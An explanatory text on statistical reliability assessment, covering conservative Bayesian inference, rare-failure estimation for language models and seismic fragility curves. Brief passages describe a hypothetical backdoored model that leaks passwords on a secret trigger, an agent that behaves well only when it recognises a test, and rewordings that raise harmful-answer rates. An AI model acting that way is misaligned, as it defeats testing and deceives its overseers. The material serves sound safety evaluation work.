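Bayesian methods let an assessor use evidence other than the test record, such as the quality of the design. But she has to state a complete prior, and she may be able to defend only a partial belief such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Peter Bishop, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed **conservative Bayesian inference** to deal with this. The assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, and the method finds, of all the priors that fit them, the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

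Zhao and colleagues use two beliefs about the probability p that a car causes a death in a given mile. The first, held with confidence θ, is that the car meets an engineering goal, p ≤ ε. The second, held with certainty, is that p is no lower than a tiny floor, here 10⁻¹⁵, because even perfect software can't prevent a tyre from bursting. They test the claim that p is at most b, a less strict bound than ε.

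If there have been no deaths, the worst prior puts all its weight on two values. The θ goes on p = ε, since of all the cars that meet the goal, this one is the least likely to have a clean record. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above b, since of all the cars that violate the claim, this one is the most likely to have a clean record. After n clean miles the assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

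θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε)

Here b is the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the goal is 100 times stricter. Zhao and colleagues give the results for θ = 10% and 90%, and the results for the other two values of θ follow from the same formula.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Clean miles needed |
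| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is undecided needs almost the same distance as in the RAND calculation. One who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs a quarter of that distance. At 95% she needs no test, because her belief already implies the claim. Most of the reduction in distance therefore comes from the prior, and the result is only as good as the reasons for that prior.

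Zhao and colleagues suggest getting those reasons from a simple safety system that can stop the car and doesn't rely on machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, and θ would be roughly the share of similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. A developer could make the same argument for an AI agent on a computer with no network connection. A θ of 90% would be hard to justify if the only safeguard is the agent's own training, because there is no long record of similarly trained agents to count.

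If the assessor's only belief concerns the goal ε, no amount of driving without failures makes her confident in a rate below ε under this method. The method also requires much more driving once failures occur. To show a 20% improvement on human drivers after 43 deaths, an assessor with θ = 90% needs 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the RAND method. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect and so very unlikely to have killed 43 people, which means the deaths count heavily against her initial belief.

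Conservative inference can also replace the flat prior in Littlewood and Strigini's question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case chance that software will survive a given number of future uses. A simple case shows how this works. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a program can't fail at all, and has no further beliefs. Let u be the probability that a faulty program would have survived the t hours so far. It would survive another t hours with probability u as well, so the chance that the clean record continues is

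(θ + (1 − θ)u²) / (θ + (1 − θ)u)

The chance is smallest when u = √θ/(1 + √θ), where it equals 2√θ/(1 + √θ). With θ = 50%, the chance of another t clean hours is at least 83%, and with θ = 10% it is at least 48%. A belief of θ = 1/9 gives a minimum of exactly one half, which is Littlewood and Strigini's figure, obtained without their flat prior.

Salako and Muhammad warn that a prior can be cautious for one claim without being cautious for another. In the example with θ = 50%, the worst faulty program fails about 0.9 times per t hours, since a much worse program would probably have failed already and a much better one would probably survive the next t hours. If the assessor reuses this prior to test the claim that the failure rate is at most 1/t, she will be 100% confident, because the prior includes only two rates, 0 and 0.9/t, and both satisfy the claim. The worst case for this claim is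 a faulty program with a failure rate just above 1/t, which makes her confidence only 73%.

### Failures that cluster

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 manipulative requests and ten paraphrases of each, and the model either resists all ten paraphrases of a request or gives in to all ten. Then 300 trials without a failure count as only 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

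*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another. According to Salako and Muhammad, work with this kind of model shows that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusions.

Failures do cluster in real records. Pan and colleagues analysed reports that companies filed in California between December 2017 and November 2019 on their tests of self-driving cars. The failures were disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, for example because the human driver takes over.

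| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | Variance relative to independent events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.0 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.1 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.1 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 3.0 |

If the disengagements were independent and the fitted trend correct, the last column would be close to 1. Waymo's monthly counts vary twice as much as that, possibly because the routes or the mix of cars changed. Waymo's 2.1% monthly improvement looks weakly significant if we assume independence, but after correcting for the extra variance, Pan and colleagues can no longer distinguish it from zero. They advise Waymo to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain significant after the correction.

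### Records that leave out too much

The same table shows how much a comparison can depend on exposure. Waymo had the most disengagements and Pony AI the fewest, but Waymo had by far the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles and Pony AI only about 190,000.

Nobody can make this correction for most AI incidents. The AI Incident Database collects cases mainly from news reports. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found 126 incidents in it. Of these, 72 concerned reliability, and 29 of those 72 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. Journalists are much more likely to write about failures that hurt someone, so the 40% figure can't be applied to AI failures in general. Pan and colleagues use such reports only to learn what kinds of failure exist, and decline to calculate rates from them.

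An absence of reported incidents is even less informative, because it may only mean that nobody was looking.

A log can also count failures correctly but omit what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car proceed. In their invented record of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. A log that records only the total of four failures does not distinguish an annoying stop from a possible collision. They find that assessors using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

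If the monitor in their example stops the car and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show that stopping was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had kept going, usually in a simulation. Similarly, a company that blocks a suspicious action by an AI agent may never learn whether it prevented a failure.

### When the evidence expires

Any change to an AI agent's model, instructions or tools can make its record obsolete, which limits what ordinary use can prove. An agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day and gets a new model every 90 days gathers at most 90,000 tasks of evidence per version. Even if it never fails, the rule of three can't bring the bound on its failure rate below 1 in 30,000. If its instructions change every week, the lowest possible bound is about 1 in 2,300.

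A change can also come from outside the model. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. No single component appears to have failed. Nobody could have foreseen the error from a perfect record that ended before the procedure was replaced.

Pan and colleagues conclude that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it includes a definition of failure, the conditions of use, and the evidence. For example, a developer could report that a particular model, with a particular set of tools and no network access, made no connection to an outside computer in 3,000 coding tasks, as recorded in a log that the agent couldn't alter. "The agent has never escaped" is inadequate because it leaves out all three. They also want the claim to include a list of changes that would make a new test necessary.

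Discarding all earlier evidence after every change seems wasteful, since the new version is often very similar to the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of that evidence an assessor can keep. In their example, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to claim with 95% confidence that it meets the human rate if θ is 90%. The company then releases version B, and the assessor believes with probability φ that B is at least as safe as A.

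| Confidence φ that version B is no worse | Further clean miles needed for version B |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor has even a 1% doubt that version B is no worse than version A, B needs another 19 million miles. With a 20% doubt, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did from scratch. This is because the assessor had a strong belief about A's design, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. B could need fewer miles if she also had direct evidence about its design.

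More evidence about version A can even increase the amount of testing that version B needs. As A's clean record becomes extremely long, most of the probability shifts to cases in which A is extraordinarily safe, including those in which B is worse than A. The record doesn't show how bad B is in those cases, so B needs more testing of its own. AI developers should probably test whether an update has made anything worse, rather than add up successful tasks across versions.

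Another response is to release each version in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars, in which a company starts with limited use and expands it as the record of safe operation grows. The statistical method gives a lower bound on the chance of getting through the next stage without a failure. Staged release limits the damage while there is little evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence last longer.

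### Can a trend replace a record?

Engineers can reply to the argument about expiry that developers change software to improve it, so they can measure how the failure rate has fallen from version to version and extrapolate to the latest one. **Reliability-growth models** do this using the intervals between failures as engineers find and repair bugs.

Butler and Finelli tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair divides the failure probability by about 4. Even if that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. But they can repair a bug only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to do so. Across the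 six programs in the experiment, the estimated time for the last bug to appear ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Most AI developers have less extreme targets, so the time needed is a smaller obstacle for them. Zhao and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that a falling trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. The prediction that matters for safety is about the latest version, and if the last change made the system much worse, the model cannot reflect this until the next failure.

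Suppose nine out of ten updates halve an agent's failure rate and the tenth multiplies it by 20. Over a run of nine good updates, the rate falls by a factor of about 500, and any growth model will fit the record well. Yet the next update multiplies the rate by 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.45 on average, so the expected failure rate more than doubles. This risk is probably greater for AI than for conventional software, because retraining can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, while fixing a bug usually leaves most of a program unchanged.

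The trend may also be in the wrong kind of failure. Disengagements are common enough to fit a growth model to, and Zhao and colleagues say that such models predicted them well in 51 months of Waymo data. But a driver may take over only because she is nervous, or may not notice a danger that passes by luck. As the car improves, she may trust it more and pay less attention, which would reduce disengagements but make the car more dangerous. A company that has to publish its disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them, whether or not this makes the car safer. The same could happen with AI agents if developers counted how often the human supervisor intervenes.

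Zhao and colleagues recommend growth models for planning tests, and they allow that a forecast could supply the prior for a conservative calculation. The forecaster would first have to show that her past statements of 99% confidence were right about 99% of the time, which people have rarely checked. Pan and colleagues treat retraining or tightening a permission as a repair, and compare the failure rate before and after it. This comparison can show that the change worked, but only once the new version has its own record.

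## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A record without failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, testers need to see failures, and the accuracy depends on how many they see. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the standard error of the estimate (its typical random error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives, for small p,

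relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

Estimating a failure probability to within about 10% takes about 100 observed failures. If the probability is 1 in a million, that means running about 100 million trials. At one cent per trial, the estimate would cost $1 million. If each trial is an hour-long task that a person has to check, it would be prohibitively expensive.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

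A burglar who guesses a six-digit code has a 1 in a million chance with each guess. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, he can find the digits one at a time and needs at most 60 guesses. **Subset simulation**, which the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001, works in a similar way. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅)

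Here F₆ is the failure F, and each earlier event is a milder version that includes the next. For a tower that fails if it sways by 50 cm, F₁ might be a sway of at least 10 cm and F₂ one of at least 15 cm. If each of the six probabilities is 0.1, their product is 10⁻⁶. The algorithm chooses the milder events as it goes along:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs, run the system on each, and score how close it comes to failing.
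2. Set a threshold that the 100 highest scores reach. An input passes it with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 inputs, and keep a change only if the score stays above the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 inputs above it. A further rule rejects some changes towards unlikely inputs, so that common inputs stay common.
4. Set a new threshold at the top 100 of these, and repeat until the threshold reaches the failure.
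5. Multiply 0.1 for each threshold passed by the share of the last 1,000 inputs that fail.

The first level takes 1,000 runs and each later one 900, so six levels take 5,500. If all the inputs were independent, each level would add a relative error of 9.5%, and the six together would have an error of √6 × 9.5%, or 23%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 30,000 runs. In practice, the same accuracy takes more runs, perhaps several times as many, because the changed inputs resemble the ones they came from. Plain sampling needs more than 18 million trials for an error of 23%. If the failure were ten times rarer, plain sampling would need ten times as many trials, while this method would need only one more level.

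*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to answers that waste computing power by running to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The prompts were random strings of 40 tokens, and the score was the length of the answer. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a high reasoning setting, the thresholds rose from 878 to 1,719 to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the answers in the last set reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

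In four cases, Eshra and colleagues were also able to use plain sampling, and the average of five runs of their method fell within the sampling estimate's margin of error. They don't claim that their method is accurate for much rarer failures. The estimate also depends heavily on the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano ran past the limit on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the method to compare models on the same prompts, and don't present the results as failure rates in ordinary use.

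### Making failures common and correcting for it

Testers can also use **importance sampling**, choosing inputs that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for that choice. If an input has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the test, each failure it causes counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is of an odd type, and that an agent fails on 1% of odd requests and never on others. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁶. If a tester makes half of her 20,000 test requests odd, she will see about 100 failures. Odd requests are 5,000 times as common in her test as in ordinary use, so she counts each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. With 100 failures, her estimate is 100/5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 10⁻⁶, with an error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need 5,000 times as many trials to reach the same precision.

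The estimate can be too low if the agent fails in a way the tester didn't think of. Suppose it also failed on one in a million ordinary requests, which would double the true probability of failure. She would have only a 1% chance of seeing such a failure in her 10,000 ordinary requests. If she saw none, she would report half the true value with a misleadingly small margin of error.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling had a lower average error on very small language models than extrapolating from the models' internal calculations.

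*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model's answers instead of its inputs. A language model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. When it answered each query 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries.

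One way to estimate the probability of a rare failure with fewer samples is to alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, and collect that version's answers. Each answer is then weighted by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. In tests, the results matched those of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, whereas subset simulation can work from the answers alone.

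They also found that an estimate for one wording of a query reveals little about other wordings. They had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to trick the target. In one case, the most effective rewording raised Llama's probability of a harmful answer from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 28%.

### Finding where failures concentrate

Importance sampling requires a tester to know which inputs to favour. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) learn this from the failures. "Five nines" means success 99.999% of the time, or one failure in 100,000. They varied the names and numbers in nine templates for grade-school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on a low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They had each model answer every question several times and used its most frequent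 answer.

The failures were systematic. On a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one, the model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the recipe's ratio had a 1 for cups of water, because the model converted cups into teaspoons without being asked.

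Kim and colleagues use the **cross-entropy method** to exploit such patterns. They start with all names and numbers equally likely, then make those that appear in questions the model gets wrong somewhat more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, they mix in some of the original distribution as a precaution and estimate the failure probability by importance sampling.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one template with 16 answers per question. With 4 answers per question, the saving on the same template was only 6%. For every other pair of model and template, the saving was at most a factor of about 17, and sometimes there was none. Voting matters because it removes random slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes almost every time. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for a system that answers only once.

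A short calculation shows why the savings vary so much. Suppose some share of failures comes from the worst 1% of inputs and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99%. If failures are rare in both groups and the tester divides her trials between them optimally, the savings are as follows.

| Share of failures from the worst 1% of inputs | Reduction in trials |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.7 times |
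| 80% | 3.5 times |
| 99% | 25 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Even if 80% of failures come from 1% of inputs, the tester needs many trials to count the other 20%. The number of trials can fall sharply only if almost all failures come from one small set of inputs.

The method can reveal differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one template, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of questions and Qwen on 0.061%, although both would score 99.9% or better on a benchmark. But when a model made no mistakes in a million questions, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper bound of 0.00053% on its failure rate, by the same logic as the rule of three.

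### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Engineers sometimes have to build a dike against a flood that happens once in 10,000 years, with only a century of records, so they extrapolate from the highest floods they have. **Extreme value theory** limits the distributions they need to consider. If the distribution of the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges as the number of draws grows, the limit belongs to one of three families, Weibull, Gumbel or Fréchet (*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025).

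Suppose a river rises 3 m above normal on one day in 100 and 4 m on one day in 1,000. The table shows one way the pattern could continue for each family.

| Family | Effect of making the event ten times rarer | Level on one day in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weibull (has a maximum) | each rise is half the last | 4.9 m |
| Gumbel | each rise is the same | 7 m |
| Fréchet (heavy tail) | the level grows by a third each time | 9.5 m |

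All three continuations fit the two observations, so the choice of family determines the forecast. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that evaluators of language models can't estimate the tail's shape reliably.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume the Gumbel family. The work, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the probability that a given query elicits the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that fails to elicit it in one attempt may have a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, and this difference is what makes extrapolation possible. They convert each probability p into a score

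ψ = −log(−log p)

The method takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line relating each score ψ to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect among a much larger number of queries.

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest elicitation probability shrinks in magnitude by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by another third to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000, and then to about 1.8 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries is therefore 10^(−1.8), or just under 2%.

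Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

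The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst. Overestimates are safer than underestimates. But the fit depends on only ten queries, so a different sample of test queries can change the forecast considerably.

Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. They predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct.

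Angell and colleagues replace the single sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any answer that an automated judge labels harmful. They used 30% of their reworded queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and the random split put rewordings of the same originals in both groups.

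*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes changing the agent instead of the forecast. Developers divide the training tasks into a small set and a large set that stands in for deployment, and train the agent so that its results on the small set give a good forecast of its worst case on the large one.

### Failures with a single trigger

All these methods assume that rare failures are continuous with milder or more common ones that testers can see. Subset simulation needs scores that rise as the failure gets closer. The cross-entropy method needs a few failures to learn from. The method from Jones and colleagues needs the worst queries in the test to belong to the same tail of the distribution as the worst queries in deployment.

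The continuum can have a large gap. Eshra and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that drew answers of at least 1,267 tokens from Nemotron Nano, and about 930 of those answers reached 20,000 tokens. Few answers stopped in between, but subset simulation still worked because a moderately long answer was a sign of an endless one.

Suppose someone has trained a model to reveal its users' passwords whenever a request contains a certain 12-character code, and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a backdoor. If one request in 10 million contains the code, a test of 1,000 random requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. If the test doesn't include the code, the model answers exactly as it would without the backdoor, so no method that relies on those answers can tell the two models apart.

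Subset simulation has no intermediate scores to guide it toward the backdoor, because a request with 11 of the 12 trigger characters scores no higher than a request with none. The cross-entropy method doesn't change its sampling after a round without failures, so it keeps drawing at random. The Gumbel forecast might be accurate for every ordinary leak and still miss the backdoor, which could cause most of the leaks.

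A similar problem arises without a planted code. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small models. The true probabilities were already known from more than 4 billion random inputs. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over texts often found no input that produced them, so it estimated their probability as zero.

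Parulekar and Liu avoided this problem by applying a form of subset simulation to the model's internal activations, which, unlike text, can change gradually. Their score measured how far the target output was behind the model's most likely output. Their estimates were less biased than those of the best existing alternative, but varied more. The method would probably not solve the backdoor problem, because testers must know which output to look for and because it relies on a statistical description of typical activations, which may not fit those that a secret code produces.

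An abrupt failure is easy to find if its trigger is common. The fraction 2/7, for example, triggers an abrupt failure, but it came up often enough in random questions for Kim and colleagues to notice it. By the rule of three, a tester needs 30 million clean requests to rule out a trigger that appears in one request in 10 million. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test and fails only in real use, no number of recognisable tests can rule out the failure.

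### Forecasting how many failures, but not when

An accurate failure probability lets a developer forecast how many failures a deployment will have, but not when they will happen. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers each harmfully with probability 10⁻⁶, which is one harmful answer a day on average. If the failures are independent, there will be between 20 and 41 of them in a 30-day month about 95% of the time. Yet about 37% of days will have none, and at a constant failure rate the time since the last failure does not help predict when the next will happen.

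More queries make the count more predictable relative to its size. Over a year, it should be within about 10% of 365. In practice, error in the estimated probability matters more than this randomness. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10, as some of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were, the expected number for the month could be 3 or 300 instead of 30.

Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to work out how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The forecasts give this limit as a number of queries. If the developer accepts a 1% chance of any harmful answer, and the probability per query is 10⁻⁶, the model can answer about 10,000 queries. At a million queries a day this takes 14 minutes, and at a thousand a day it takes ten days. To convert the limit into a date, the developer has to predict how much people will use the model and assume that they will keep asking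 the same kinds of question. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the questions change. Even if the prediction and the assumption are both right, there is a 99% chance that no harmful answer will have occurred by that date, so the date doesn't predict when one will.

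## Fragility curves in earthquake engineering

Nuclear engineers need to know whether a reactor would survive an earthquake that may not come for thousands of years. They can't shake a whole power station until it breaks, so they estimate how much shaking each part can take and plot its probability of failure as a fragility curve.

Engineers keep the fragility curve separate from demand frequency because demand frequency is much harder to estimate. Ellingwood (1994), in *Validation of Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments of Nuclear Power Plants*, cites a risk study of the Zion plant in Illinois in which the plausible range for the frequency of a radioactive release spanned a factor of 1,000. Most of the spread in seismic risk studies comes from disagreement about how often strong earthquakes occur. Such a wide range is little help to a regulator deciding whether a plant is safe enough,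 but engineers can get a narrower estimate of the plant's strength by examining it.

The standard method comes from Kennedy, Cornell and colleagues' *Probabilistic Seismic Safety Study of an Existing Nuclear Power Plant* (1980), a study of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. They estimated how often strong shaking would occur at the site and how likely each structure, pipe and control was to fail at a given strength of shaking, then combined the two to find the probability that an earthquake would melt the reactor core. Unlike earlier studies, theirs included the uncertainty in both estimates. Kennedy and M. K. Ravindra expanded and updated the method in 1984.

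### The lognormal model

Engineers usually measure shaking by the peak acceleration of the ground, in units of g, the acceleration of a falling object. A component's capacity A is the peak acceleration at which it fails, which makes it a critical stress. Kennedy and colleagues write it as a product:

A = A_m × R × U

A_m is the best estimate of the median capacity. R and U are random factors with a median of 1, and their logarithms follow normal distributions with standard deviations β_R and β_U. A β of 0.25 means that the factor typically raises or lowers the capacity by a factor of about exp(0.25) = 1.28.

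β_R represents randomness. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a building in different ways, and two batches of steel can differ in strength. β_U represents lack of knowledge, such as incomplete information about the materials or approximations in the calculation. More research can reduce β_U but not β_R, so Kennedy and colleagues recommend keeping them separate instead of reporting a single probability.

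A component fails at acceleration a if its capacity is below a. If we knew U, only R would be random, and taking logarithms would give

P(failure | a, U) = Φ[(ln(a/A_m) − ln U) / β_R]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since we don't know U, we have a whole family of curves. With probability Q, ln U is above −β_U Φ⁻¹(Q), so we can be confident to degree Q that the probability of failure is at most

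Φ[(ln(a/A_m) + β_U Φ⁻¹(Q)) / β_R]

Averaging over U gives a single mean curve, Φ[ln(a/A_m)/β_C], where β_C = √(β_R² + β_U²).

Suppose a water tank has A_m = 0.9 g, β_R = 0.25 and β_U = 0.35, so that β_C is 0.43. The table gives its probability of failure on four of these curves.

| Peak acceleration | 5% confidence | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | Mean curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.334 g | below 0.001% | 0.004% | 5% | 1% |
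| 0.6 g | 0.004% | 5% | 75% | 17% |
| 0.9 g | 1% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 1.2 g | 12% | 88% | over 99.9% | 75% |

At 0.9 g, the probability of failure could plausibly be anything from 1% to 99%. The mean of 50% therefore mostly reflects how little is known about this particular tank. It doesn't mean that half of all earthquakes of that strength would break it.

### HCLPF capacity

A family of curves is awkward for a regulator who has to decide whether a plant is strong enough. Kennedy, Murray and colleagues (1989) explain in *Assessment of Seismic Margin Calculation Methods* that engineers introduced a single number for this purpose, the **HCLPF capacity** ("high confidence of low probability of failure"). It is the acceleration at which we are 95% confident that the probability of failure is at most 5%. Engineers first used it to interpret a study of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania and then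 a study of Millstone 3 in Connecticut.

To derive it, we set Q to 95% and the probability of failure to 5%. Because Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645,

ln(a/A_m) + 1.645 β_U = −1.645 β_R

Solving for a, and rounding 1.645 to 1.65 as engineers often do, gives

HCLPF = A_m exp[−1.65(β_R + β_U)]

For the tank, this is 0.9 × exp(−0.99), or about 0.33 g.

On the mean curve, the probability of failure at the HCLPF capacity is usually close to 1%. The 1% point of that curve is A_m exp(−2.326 β_C), which is also about 0.33 g for the tank. The two formulas agree exactly if β_R and β_U are equal, because β_R + β_U is then √2 × β_C, and 1.645 × √2 = 2.326. If either β_R or β_U is zero, the HCLPF capacity is the 5% point instead.

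A component's probability of failure rises gradually above its HCLPF capacity. In the 1989 study, Kennedy and colleagues found that the median capacity was at least twice the HCLPF capacity. For the tank, the ratio is 2.7.

Research can raise the HCLPF capacity even if nobody strengthens the component. If tests of the tank's materials halved β_U and left the median unchanged, the HCLPF capacity would rise from 0.33 g to 0.45 g. Ellingwood calculated that removing all lack of knowledge about the components at Limerick would raise the plant's HCLPF capacity from 0.32 g to 0.54 g. A low HCLPF capacity can therefore mean that a plant is weak or that engineers know little about it.

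### From the curve to an annual probability

To find how often the tank will fail, we need to know how often each strength of shaking occurs. Let H(a) be the number of times a year that the peak acceleration exceeds a. Earthquake engineers call its graph a hazard curve. The annual frequency of failure is

∫ P(failure | a) × (−dH/da) da

This is the law of total probability for continuous stress, with −dH/da as the demand frequency. When the result is small, it nearly equals the annual probability of failure.

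Suppose shaking above 0.9 g occurs once in 100,000 years at the tank's site, and doubling the acceleration makes such shaking eight times as rare. The table divides the integral, computed with the tank's mean curve, into ranges of acceleration.

| Peak acceleration | Occurrences per million years | Average probability of failure | Failures per million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 g | very many | at most 0.5% | 0.9 |
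| 0.3 to 0.6 g | 236 | 3% | 7.9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 g | 24 | 29% | 6.9 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 g | 5.8 | 61% | 3.5 |
| Above 1.2 g | 4.2 | 88% | 3.7 |

The total is 23 failures per million years, or an annual probability of about 1 in 43,000. More than two thirds of these failures come from shaking below the median capacity, because weaker earthquakes are much more common. The lower part of the curve therefore matters most, but it also has the fewest observed failures.

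There is a shortcut if H(a) is proportional to a^(−α), as it roughly is for strong shaking. Ellingwood shows that the integral is then

H(A_m) × exp(α² β_C² / 2)

For the tank, α is 3 because 2³ = 8. The formula gives 10⁻⁵ × 2.3, the same result as the table. In the hazard studies he reviewed, α ranged from about 2.3 to 4.4.

If shaking of every strength is ten times as frequent as seismologists estimated, all the occurrences in the table increase tenfold, and the tank fails 230 times per million years instead of 23. Its HCLPF capacity is still 0.33 g, because the formula for it doesn't include how often shaking occurs.

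Two teams had produced competing hazard curves for the Millstone 3 nuclear plant. When Ellingwood replaced one team's curves with the other's and kept the fragility curves the same, the mean annual probability of core damage rose elevenfold, from 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. The plant's HCLPF capacity was 0.27 g in both cases.

Engineers who know only the HCLPF capacity can still roughly estimate the annual probability of failure. Ellingwood suggests dividing the annual probability that shaking exceeds the HCLPF capacity by ten. The true divisor ranged from 7 to 14 across seven accident sequences at Limerick and Millstone 3, and it is between 8 and 9 for the tank. Ellingwood cautions that the rule needs further study. The rule also requires a hazard curve, so its result is as uncertain as that curve.

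### Where the numbers come from

Engineers rarely have enough failures to fit a curve directly, so they usually start from the ground acceleration the plant was designed for and multiply it by the safety margins in the design. If the design acceleration is 0.15 g, the material is 3 times as strong as it had to be, and the building shakes half as much as the designers assumed, the median capacity is 0.15 × 3 × 2 = 0.9 g. Each factor has its own β_R and β_U. Engineers combine the β_R values by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and do the same for the β_U values.

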